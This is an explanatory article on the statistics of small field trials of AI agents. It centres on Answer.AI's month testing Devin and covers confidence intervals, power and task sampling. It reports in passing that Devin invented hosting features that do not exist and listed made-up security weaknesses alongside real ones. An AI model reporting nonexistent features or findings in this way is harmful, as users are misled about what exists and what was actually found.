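# What small field trials of AI agents can and cannot establish

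## What a small field trial is, and one trial of twenty tasks

A small field trial is a test of an AI agent on roughly ten to thirty real tasks, or with about that many people, in the setting where the agent would do its work. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each agent in it consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop between them. A trial result applies to that combination, since the same model in another scaffold is a different agent.

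Most people judge how good an agent is by its benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed, published set of tasks with expected results, and the score is the share of tasks the agent passes under the benchmark's own grading. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that three-quarters of its case-study teams, which build agents for real use, had no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions.

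One reason for a team to run its own trial is that benchmark tasks differ from its work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that software can check, and calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work, which draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a code base. A two-hour task in its set is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee does in that time. By contrast, the tasks that companies supplied for *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from production work, have constraints that outsiders cannot see, and experts in the field judge the results on several criteria at once.

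Agents also change within months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two models that Anthropic released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer five hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so at tasks that would take about twelve. A team that spends a month on a trial and another month writing it up may describe an agent that its maker has already replaced. Of 27 companies that sell products built on such models and answered a survey for *AlphaEval*, 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. So someone on the team picks twenty tasks and tries the agent on them.

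### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Devin is an AI agent for software engineering that the start-up Cognition announced in March 2024. A user describes a task in the chat program Slack, and Devin works on it in its own computing environment, which has a browser, a code editor and a command line. Cognition's *Devin is now generally available* (2024) set the price at $500 a month from 10 December of that year. It recommended starting with small bugs, first drafts of backlog tasks and targeted code changes, and keeping sessions under about three hours.

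*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes what happened when three practitioners at the AI lab Answer.AI gave Devin twenty of their own tasks over one month. They wanted to provide a detailed account because there was a lot of excitement about Devin online but little detailed reporting from people who had used it.

The first tasks went well. Devin moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet in about an hour, guiding the user through the menus of Google's cloud console and needing only a few minutes of the user's time. Working entirely from a phone, Whitaker then had it build a tracker for the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn. Encouraged, the team gave Devin more tasks, most of which went badly. It got stuck parsing web pages when asked to collect an author's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar. Its code for linking two applications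 was so tangled that the user gave up on it. The team also asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on the hosting service Railway. Railway does not allow this, but Devin tried for more than a day and invented features that Railway lacks.

Research tasks brought one success, a plan for a Discord bot, which the user counted as a success although some of the code was wrong, because a general idea was all the task called for. On existing code Devin had no successes. Its security review of a repository of under 700 lines found some real weaknesses and made up others. Three of the five attempts to modify a project foundered on nbdev, a tool for writing Python software in notebooks. On another, a check for conflicts between user input and a database, one team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes.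 The authors' appendix lists every task with its outcome:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New projects | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modifying existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin "rarely worked", Husain and colleagues concluded, and its autonomy had become a liability, since it would spend days on impossible solutions. They decided to stay with tools such as Cursor, an AI code editor in which the developer steers step by step. What troubled them more than the failures was that they could see no pattern in what worked: tasks that resembled the early successes failed too. (Whitaker came close to naming one all the same, remarking that Devin could do tasks so small and well-defined that it was quicker to do them oneself.)

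The kind of task may have affected the outcome, but three successes are too few to tell. All three were among the eleven tasks that started something new or asked for research, and none were among the nine on existing code. If the kind of task made no difference, three successes scattered at random over the twenty tasks would still all fall among those eleven about one time in seven.

A Stanford researcher who builds agents wrote *Hands-on Experience with Devin* in response, after a month's subscription. The two heaviest users had run into similar failures, which the researcher sorted by cause, including poor communication with the user and poor awareness of what the working environment allowed. This is good evidence that such failures exist, but it adds little about how often they occur.

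The trial tested an agent from 2024. Husain and colleagues gave neither the version nor the exact dates, but they published on 8 January 2025, so most of their month of testing fell in 2024. According to Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025), by November 2025 customers were merging 67% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that Devin opened, up from 34% a year earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had agents that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Journalists continued to quote the trial's three successes in twenty, for instance in Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), which describes Devin's early troubles.

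### Samples, rates and chance

Other people care about twenty finished tasks only as a guide to tasks that nobody has tried yet. Statisticians call the tasks in the trial the sample, and they call the larger set those tasks represent the population. If a team expects 400 bug reports next year and gives an agent 20 of them, the 400 are the population and the 20 are the sample. The population in the Devin trial is harder to define, but it is something like the tasks that three people at one company thought of giving to Devin that winter. Two of the three successes came before the team scaled up its testing.

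The target quantity, which statisticians call the "estimand", is the exact number that a trial is meant to estimate. Stating it means specifying the tasks, the agent set-up and the definition of success. For the team with the bug reports, it might be the share of next year's reports that this agent, with access to the code and the test suite, would close with a fix that a maintainer accepts unchanged. Changing the tasks, the set-up or the definition of success changes the number. For example, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, 79% of checks of training runs, and 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of finished models).

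Cognition's 34% and Answer.AI's 15% (three in twenty) both describe Devin at about the same time, but they measure different quantities that are easy to confuse. Cognition's figure is a share of pull requests, and Answer.AI's is a share of tasks. If Devin gets stuck and never opens a pull request, the attempt counts as a failure in Answer.AI's figure and is left out of Cognition's. Cognition's customers also gave Devin different work than Answer.AI did. More recently, Cognition (2026) announced that daily merged pull requests had risen 95% since September. That number grows as Cognition adds customers, so it doesn't show how often Devin succeeds.

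An agent's success rate is the share of all tasks of a stated kind that it would complete. A trial can only estimate this rate from the share of successes in its sample, which depends on how success is defined. Devin's share is 15% (3 of 20) if the three inconclusive tasks count as failures, 18% (3 of 17) if they are left out, and 30% (6 of 20) if they count as successes.

The count also depends on chance, because a different twenty tasks would have given a different count. An agent with a true success rate of 30% finishes six tasks in twenty on average, but about one such trial in nine ends with three successes or fewer. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that over many trials 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For 3 successes in 20, the range runs from about 3% to about 38%.

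Large tests also have wide intervals when few of their tasks are relevant to the question. Cotra gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, around an estimate of twelve hours, because the benchmark had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Adding tasks can narrow the interval. After METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and roughly doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But a larger set doesn't correct for a biased selection of tasks, since the interval accounts only for random variation in which tasks were drawn.

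Power is the probability that a trial detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Suppose a team knows from long use that its present agent finishes half of its tasks. It tries a new agent on twenty tasks and will call it better if it finishes at least fifteen, a threshold that an agent no better than the old one would reach only about 2% of the time. If the new agent's true rate is 70%, which is a large improvement, it will reach fifteen only 42% of the time. The trial's power is therefore 42%, and the team will miss the improvement more often than not. With a hundred tasks and an equally strict threshold, the power would be about 98%.

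### Four kinds of claim

People use trials to support four kinds of claims: that something happens at all, that it happens at a certain rate, that one option beats another, and that something does not happen. Three people at Answer.AI made all four kinds of claims based on the same twenty tasks, which support some of the claims better than others.

The Railway task shows that an agent can spend more than a day on an impossible request. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, so the size of the sample and the way the team chose it don't matter much.

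"Rarely worked" is a claim about a rate. Supporting it takes a sample that resembles the population, with enough tasks to estimate the rate as precisely as the purpose requires. Halving the width of the interval around the estimate requires about four times as many tasks.

The preference for Cursor compares two tools, so chance affects two results instead of one. To measure a difference between two agents on separate tasks as precisely as a single rate, a team needs about twice as many tasks for each agent, or four times as many in all. It also needs a fair comparison. Husain and colleagues finished one of Devin's failed tasks in Cursor and guessed that another would have gone well there, so their preference must rest mostly on experience from outside the trial. By contrast, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned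 people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, to make a training script run faster within eight hours of active work. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Because assignment was random, only luck could have put the better programmers in one group, and an interval can account for luck.

Whitaker's verdict that Devin had "no real niche" means that there is no kind of work for which Devin would be worth using. Claims that something does not happen need the most evidence, because a run of trials can easily miss an event that is merely uncommon. Devin failed all five tasks that involved modifying existing code. Even if the five results were independent, an agent with a true success rate of 30% on such work would fail five in a row about one time in six. Rarer events are even easier to miss. An agent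 that wrongly destroys a file on one task in a hundred would have about an 82% chance of getting through a trial of twenty tasks without doing so.

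## How much twenty results say about a success rate

The range of 3% to 38% for Devin's success rate comes from the binomial model, which describes how much a count of successes varies from one trial to the next. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and that the outcome of one attempt does not affect the others.

Under those assumptions, the chance that an agent succeeds on three particular tasks and fails on the other seventeen is p³(1 − p)¹⁷. There are 1,140 ways to choose which three of the twenty tasks succeed, so the chance of exactly three successes is 1,140 × p³(1 − p)¹⁷. For k successes in n tasks the formula is

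P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n.

An agent with a true success rate of 15% would get exactly three successes in 24% of twenty-task trials. The probability is 19% at a true rate of 10%, 7% at 30%, and 0.1% at 50%. Devin's three successes are less than three times as likely at 10% as at 30%, so they are only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one, even though the difference would matter a great deal to a team using the agent.

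The formula still holds when tasks differ in difficulty, provided that they are drawn at random from a task pool, the full list of tasks that the trial is meant to represent. If half of the pool is trivial for the agent and half is impossible, a task drawn at random has a 50% chance of success, and the count follows the formula with p as the pool's average success rate. Answer.AI did not draw its tasks at random, and some of them were related (three failed on the same tool, nbdev). The intervals below therefore allow only for luck, and allowing for the related tasks would make them wider.

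### Four intervals from the same count

| Method | 95% interval for 3 successes in 20 |
|---|---|
| Textbook normal formula (Wald) | −1% to 31% |
| Wilson | 5% to 36% |
| Clopper-Pearson ("exact") | 3% to 38% |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 5% to 36% |

The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The width of the curve depends on the standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of successes. For Devin that is √(0.15 × 0.85/20), or 8 percentage points. Since 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, the interval is 15% plus or minus 16 points. Its lower end is below zero, which is impossible for a success rate.

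Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, worked out when this happens. By their formula, the interval for a trial of twenty tasks extends below 0% when there are one, two or three successes, and above 100% when there are seventeen, eighteen or nineteen. With no successes, or with twenty, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly. Both faults appeared when they calculated these intervals for a real twenty-question test from the software company LangChain, in which agents spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter.

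The weak point is the standard error. The Wald formula computes it from the observed 15%, but the spread of possible counts depends on the true rate, which may be quite different. If the true rate were 36%, the standard error would be about 11 points, and a result 21 points too low would be only just within the expected range. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, allows for this. It keeps every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error computed at the candidate rate. Solving for the two ends gives

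(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Devin's Wilson interval runs from 5.2% to 36.0%. Its midpoint is 21%, well above the observed 15%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, explains that the method in effect adds about four imaginary results, half of them successes. The statisticians Agresti and Coull based a simpler hand calculation on this, which adds two successes and two failures and then applies the textbook formula. For Devin, that makes five successes in 24 and an interval of 5% to 37%. When the observed share is high, the same adjustment pulls the interval down. In Anglin's example, software that finds 88% of 30 relevant texts has a Wald interval of 76% to 99.6% and a Wilson interval of 72% to 95.5%.

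Clopper and Pearson's method, published in 1934, calculates the interval directly from the binomial formula. The upper end is the success rate at which three or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which three or more would happen 2.5% of the time. Over many trials, at least 95% of these intervals contain the true rate, whatever that rate is. Because counts are whole numbers, the method can't achieve exactly 95% at every rate, so it uses wider intervals to avoid falling below it. In a spreadsheet, the two ends for Devin are BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 18) and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 17).

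The Bayesian method begins with a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about the rate before the trial. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Multiplying the prior by the chance of the observed result at each rate gives, after rescaling, the posterior, the distribution of belief after the trial. With three successes and seventeen failures, the posterior is proportional to p³(1 − p)¹⁷, which is a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 18 (the numbers of successes and failures, each plus one). The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 5% to 36%.

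Under this posterior, there is about a 9% chance that Devin's true rate was above 30%, and an 18% chance that it would have completed the next task of the same kind. A confidence interval doesn't give such probabilities. Its 95% describes how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate over many trials, although Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly read it as the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate.

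But the answer depends on the prior. A uniform prior has the same effect as adding two tasks, one success and one failure, so it matters little. If a team had earlier watched a similar agent finish ten of twenty tasks and included those results in full in its prior, its best estimate after Devin's three in twenty would be 33%, compared with 18% under a uniform prior. With so few tasks, a confident prior can affect the estimate as much as the trial does, so a team that uses one should also report the result under a uniform prior.

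The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a single success rate. Clopper-Pearson suits claims where overconfidence would be harmful, because its coverage is guaranteed, and the Bayesian method suits decisions that need a probability or build on earlier trials. There is no reason to use the Wald formula at this sample size. The choice among the other three matters less than how the tasks are graded. If one of Devin's three inconclusive tasks were counted as a success, the upper end of the Wilson interval would rise from 36% to 42%.

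### Tests of the methods on known rates

Nobody can tell from one trial whether its interval contains the true success rate. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true rate and can therefore calculate the share of a method's intervals that contain it. This share is the method's coverage, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

The Wald formula's interval should miss the true success rate one time in twenty, but it can miss far more often. An agent with a true rate of 5% scores zero in 36% of twenty-task trials, and in each of those trials the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

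Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by drawing 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100% and simulating 200 evaluations for each rate at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With few questions, the intervals from the normal formula were much too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated coverage at every size. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of questions above which the normal formula becomes safe, arguing that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

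This test may favour the Bayesian method, because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. In those simulations, the Bayesian intervals were too wide when there were few questions, which is safer than being too narrow.

Statisticians had known about the problem for decades. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called the Wald interval's coverage "chaotic" and found that the usual textbook rules for when to use it are unreliable. For small samples, they recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior, the Jeffreys prior.

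*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most detailed recent advice and introduces evalstats, a free tool that picks a statistical method to suit the data. Arawjo chose the tool's defaults by running simulations with twelve true rates between 2% and 98%, and repeated the tests on small random samples from real benchmark results. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true rate.

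| Method | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items | 15 items from real benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69% | 88% | 91% | 85% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69% | 88% | 91% | 86% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 97% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The Wald figure of 69% is so low partly because seven of the twelve simulated rates lie within ten points of 0% or 100%, where the formula does worst. It did better on real benchmark results but still missed the true rate three times as often as it should. Clopper-Pearson covered the true rate too often, 99% of the time with fifteen items.

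The bootstrap performs poorly here despite its reputation for working with almost any data. It draws twenty results at random, with repeats, from the trial's own twenty, does this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting success rates. But so few results represent the population poorly. If a trial has no successes, every resample has none either, and the interval has no width. For Devin, which succeeded three times, the bootstrap gives 0% to 30%, although a true rate of 0% is impossible after even one success. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. In separate simulations with 10 to 250 texts, Anglin also found the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap the least accurate of the methods tested.

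The warning is about small samples. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of bootstrap that accounts for related tasks when it reports the overall score on a benchmark of 387 scenarios. It uses Wilson intervals for repeated attempts at a single task.

For a single success rate, Arawjo and Bowyer et al. both recommend the Wilson interval, though Bowyer et al. consider the uniform-prior Bayesian interval equally good. Arawjo prefers to keep to non-Bayesian methods for consistency. The simulations give another reason to prefer Wilson, because the uniform-prior interval covered the true rate only 81% of the time in its worst scenario, compared with 91% for Wilson.

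They disagree more sharply about paired comparisons, in which two agents attempt the same tasks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that draws 10,000 combinations of two success rates and a correlation from the prior, then weights each by how well it fits the results. Arawjo reports that this method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. A likely reason is that a larger sample fits a narrower range of rates, so few of the 10,000 draws fall in that range and the estimate depends on those few. Arawjo recommends an adjusted textbook formula by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case coverage (92% against 89%), gave fewer false alarms and ran about eighty times faster. In a trial of twenty tasks the choice hardly matters. With fifteen items both methods covered the true difference about 99% of the time, and across all the simulated sample sizes the Bayesian method detected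 real differences slightly more often (24% against 20%). The Bonett-Price formula is the better choice for a test set that will grow.

The two papers also differ on the minimum sample size. Evalstats prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, but Bowyer and colleagues found that Wilson intervals were accurate with as few as three questions. Arawjo sets the limit partly because it is hard to limit false alarms in such small comparisons without missing real differences, and partly because corrections for AI graders' errors work badly with very few human labels. Neither reason applies to a single success rate graded by people, and Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals from ten items up. A team with twelve results can therefore report a Wilson interval, which will be accurate but very wide.

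### How slowly precision grows

An agent that succeeds on exactly half of its tasks has these exact intervals:

| Tasks | Successes | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19% to 81% | 63 points |
| 20 | 10 | 27% to 73% | 46 points |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% | 20 points |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% | 10 points |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many tasks. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of tasks. A team needs about a hundred tasks to estimate such a rate to within ten points, and about four hundred to estimate it to within five. Rates near 0% or 100% are somewhat easier to estimate precisely. For example, fifteen successes in a hundred tasks give a 95% Wilson interval of 9% to 23%.

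The first tasks in a trial reduce uncertainty far more than later ones. At a 50% result, going from 20 tasks to 40 narrows the interval by about 13 percentage points, while going from 100 to 120 narrows it by about two. If the answer is still unclear after 20 tasks, running another 20 may well be worth the effort.

In an example from Arawjo, a small language model sorted 120 customer support tickets into categories using each of eight versions of a prompt. Arawjo then simulated a developer who tests the prompts on only twenty of those tickets. If the developer picked the highest-scoring prompt, it was an inferior one 43% of the time. After adjusting for the 28 possible comparisons among eight prompts, evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of twenty tickets, but in 97% of draws of eighty.

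### Five tasks of one kind

Splitting a small trial by kind of task makes every part smaller still. Husain and colleagues thought Devin's failures on existing code were perhaps the most worrying, and it did fail all five tasks that involved modifying a project. The upper end of the exact interval is the rate at which five straight failures would happen 2.5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁵ = 0.025 gives p = 52%. Devin could therefore have been able to do half of such work and still have failed all five by bad luck. (The same calculation applies when a safety trial records no harmful event.)

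| Kind of task | Successes | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 2 of 8 | 3% to 65% |
| Research | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Analysing existing code | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |
| Modifying existing code | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |

The four intervals overlap almost completely, so we can't conclude from them that Devin was worse at existing code or that it was equally bad at everything.

With only three successes, Husain and colleagues would probably have seen no pattern in what worked even if there was one. The most natural guess is that Devin did better on new projects. It succeeded on two of eight new projects and one of the twelve other tasks, a rate three times as high. But if the three successes were scattered at random over the twenty tasks, they would favour new projects at least this strongly 34% of the time (Fisher's exact test), since 392 of the 1,140 ways to place them put two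 or more among the eight new projects. Chance produces a difference this large too often for it to be evidence of a pattern.

If all three successes had been new projects, the difference between new projects and other tasks would have just met the conventional 5% threshold, because the probability of that result by chance is 56 in 1,140, or 4.9%. No less extreme arrangement would have met it. For the split between existing code and everything else, even the most extreme arrangement, which is the one that occurred, misses the threshold, because chance produces it one time in seven.

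A trial like this would also miss most real patterns. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of new projects and 10% of everything else. If a team gives it eight new projects and twelve other tasks, Fisher's exact test will give a p-value below 5% only about 27% of the time. Later failures on tasks that resemble the early successes do not count against a pattern either. If Devin could do half of all tasks that connect one web service to another, the next such task after a success would still fail half the time.

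It is also easy to mistake chance for a pattern in twenty results. The tasks differ in many ways, such as language, length, who wrote the request and how much documentation there was, and someone who checks enough of these differences will find one that seems to separate the successes from the failures. With ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A team that cares about a particular kind of task should name it before the trial starts, include enough of those tasks to assess them separately, and treat any patterns it notices afterwards as ideas to test in the next trial.

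### What three successes rule out

Twenty tasks are enough to reject a success rate far from the observed one. If an agent succeeds half the time, all 1,048,576 possible sequences of twenty successes and failures are equally likely, and 1,351 of them contain three successes or fewer. Such an agent would therefore do as badly as Devin about once in 800 trials of twenty tasks. On a uniform prior, the probability that Devin's true success rate was above 50% is about one in 1,300.

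The three inconclusive tasks could weaken this conclusion if they counted as successes. Judging by the notes Husain and colleagues kept, only the security review, which found some real weaknesses, has much claim to be one. Another of the three was the impossible Railway deployment. In the third, Devin had to find out why a login key was not reaching a server. It kept looking at the setup script when the cause lay elsewhere, and the user wrote that it was no help. Counting the security review gives Devin four successes in twenty, and an agent with a true rate of 50% would do that badly or worse about once in 170 trials. Counting all three tasks gives it six, and the same agent would do that badly or worse about once in seventeen trials.

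On tasks like the ones Answer.AI chose, Devin failed more often than it succeeded, so a team that wanted an agent to finish most of its tasks could reject Devin after twenty. A team that needed only a quarter of its tasks finished could not have rejected Devin on this evidence, because an agent with a true success rate of 25% completes three or fewer of twenty tasks in nearly one trial in four.

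## Choosing the tasks and counting the independent ones

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which tasks are drawn from a pool, so it describes a population only if someone has defined that pool. Answer.AI never listed one, so the range of 5% to 36% for Devin doesn't describe Answer.AI's work that winter or software tasks in general.

One way round this is to imagine the pool that the tasks were drawn from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Imagining such a population is reasonable for a benchmark with thousands of similar maths questions, but the one behind the Devin trial is so vague that readers can't tell whether their own work resembles it.

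An agent's success rate depends partly on the mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the harder task makes up three-quarters of the work, the agent's overall success rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. A trial that gives the two tasks equal weight will produce a rate near 50%, and repeating the attempts will only bring it closer to that figure.

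Even published benchmarks seldom choose their tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17% used any random sampling, while 39% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. It mentions the reuse of questions from AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it copes with larger numbers.

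### How people pick tasks

Many teams give the agent whatever comes up that week, and it is hard to predict which way this biases the result. The week before a release may be full of small bug fixes that make the agent look better than it is, while another week may be mostly one awkward migration. People also choose which tasks to hand over, as developers did when they withheld tasks from a 2026 METR study.

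Picking tasks that seem suited to the agent raises the success rate. Cognition's advice to start Devin on small bugs and targeted changes was sensible for a new customer, but a trial that follows it measures success only on those kinds of tasks. This is fine if the target quantity is defined that way.

Choosing tasks because the agent is likely to fail them lowers its measured success rate, sometimes by a lot. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing a subset of benchmark tasks, using the published results of 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, a typical agent's success rate on 100 random tasks differed from its rate on all 500 by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 25.8 points for the 100 tasks that a language model had judged hardest.

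Teams like to use tasks with ready-made tests because they can grade them automatically, as METR could in its trial of 18 issues. Such tasks probably raise the agent's success rate, since work that comes with a test tends to be well specified. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of filter in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*. They took bugs that had already been fixed from Google's issue tracker and dropped those whose fixes changed file types that are hard to test, such as web pages and configuration files. They also dropped human-reported bugs whose fixes touched no test file, fixes of 150 lines or more, and reports with screenshots. Another rule removed bugs whose tests required a particular name or value that nobody could have worked out from the report. That rule prevents unfair failures, but most of the others remove work that a Google developer still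 has to do.

A less obvious bias comes from including the early successes that led to a trial in its results. Answer.AI counted Devin's two early successes, but it might not have published a trial if those tasks had gone badly. Suppose that teams try two tasks and continue to twenty only if both succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 10% would then average 19% in the trials that reach twenty, because the first two results are always successes. Without its two early successes, Devin has one success in eighteen tasks, with a Wilson interval of 1% to 26%.

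A team that follows up an agent's failures with simpler versions of the same job also adds tasks in the areas where the agent is weak. After Devin failed to match the visual themes of two design libraries, a team member asked it for a minimal theme as a starting point, and it failed again. Husain and colleagues counted both tasks.

### Drawing the list

A team can avoid most of these problems in an afternoon by making a list and drawing from it before the agent attempts anything.

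The list should contain every task of the stated kind from some period, such as all the tickets that users opened in the last six months. A list of currently open tickets is easier to get but less representative, because developers close the easy ones quickly and too many of the rest are vague, difficult or unwanted. The team can include closed tickets if it can restore the code to its state before the fix, as Rondon and colleagues did.

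The team then writes down its exclusion rules and the number of tickets each one removes. Typical reasons for exclusion are confidential data or a system that the agent can't reach. Real users also make impossible requests, like the one about Railway. If the agent will receive such requests at work, they belong in the pool, and the team has to decide in advance what counts as a good response. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises instead that every task should be passable by an agent that follows its instructions correctly, which makes sense in a test that developers use to improve an agent.

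Excluding tasks from a trial narrows the claim it can support. Suppose a team lists 250 tickets, excludes 50, and estimates that the agent would complete 60% of the remaining 200. Its completion rate on the full list would then be between 48%, if it could complete none of the excluded tickets, and 68%, if it could complete all of them.

The team then sorts the 200 tickets into strata, which are groups that probably differ in success rate, and draws at random from each. Sorting by type and length is usually enough. Asgari and colleagues show how much length can matter. Among reports about the web framework Django that contained no error trace, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed on 9 of the 59 shortest and 7 of the 14 longest. Large test sets can support finer divisions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes drawing 345 pairs of agent tasks from groups defined by combining five labels, four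 of which had three levels each. Those four alone give 81 combinations, far too many for a trial of twenty tasks.

The team can draw the tickets in a spreadsheet by giving each one a random number, sorting each group by that number, and taking tickets from the top. The team saves the sorted list before the first run. If a drawn ticket breaks an exclusion rule, the team replaces it with the next one in its group, but it keeps tickets that merely look unpromising.

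The table shows two ways to draw twenty tickets, with results for the equal draw.

| Kind of ticket | In the pool | Proportional draw | Equal draw | Successes in equal draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bug fixes | 100 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Long bug fixes | 40 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Short features | 40 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Long features | 20 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 20 | 20 | 9 |

In a proportional draw, each group has the same share of the sample as of the pool, so the sample's success rate directly estimates the pool's. Stratifying guarantees that every group is present, whereas a simple random draw of twenty tickets would contain no long features about 11% of the time. Stratifying also improves precision when success rates differ between groups. If the agent's true rates in the four groups were 80%, 40%, 60% and 0%, a proportional draw of twenty would be as precise as a simple random draw of about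 27.

A team that especially wants to know about long features might prefer the equal draw. The raw result, 9 of 20 or 45%, is then misleading, because short bug fixes are half of the pool and only a quarter of the sample. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each group's success rate by its share of the pool:

0.5 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.1 × 0% = 60%

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because five short bug fixes now represent a hundred tickets. A standard approximation of the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tasks that would be as precise, is (Σw)² / Σw². Each result's weight w is its group's share of the pool divided by the number of tasks drawn from that group. Here the effective sample size is 14.7, and the Wilson interval around 60% runs from about 36% to 80%. With 12 successes in a proportional draw of twenty, the interval would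 run from 39% to 78%. A team should draw proportionally unless it has a particular question about a small group.

Reweighting also helps with published results. Passerine, the agent that Rondon and colleagues built, produced a patch that passed the tests for 73% of 100 machine-reported bugs and 25.6% of 78 human-reported ones, with twenty attempts at each bug. The agent dates from January 2025, so these rates are out of date. Pooling all 178 bugs gives 52%, but that figure depends on how many bugs of each kind the researchers chose to include. In a company where people report 80% of the bugs, the same rates would give 35%.

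The evidence that spreading tasks over categories improves estimates is good but uneven. Asgari and colleagues tested a method that sorts tasks by features such as project and length and takes one from each category in turn. It cut the typical error on SWE-bench Verified from 3.3 points to 1.8. On a benchmark where the subset had only nine tasks, about the size of a small field trial, it cut the error from 9.3 points to 4.4. On a set of programming contest problems, however, it raised the error from 4.2 points to 13.8. A likely reason is that the method takes the longest task in each category first, rather than a random one, and ignores the size of the category. The contest problems it chose were harder than average, with 46 failures in 62 tasks, compared with 37 in a random draw. Drawing tasks at random within each category and weighting by category size avoids both faults.

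### Related tasks

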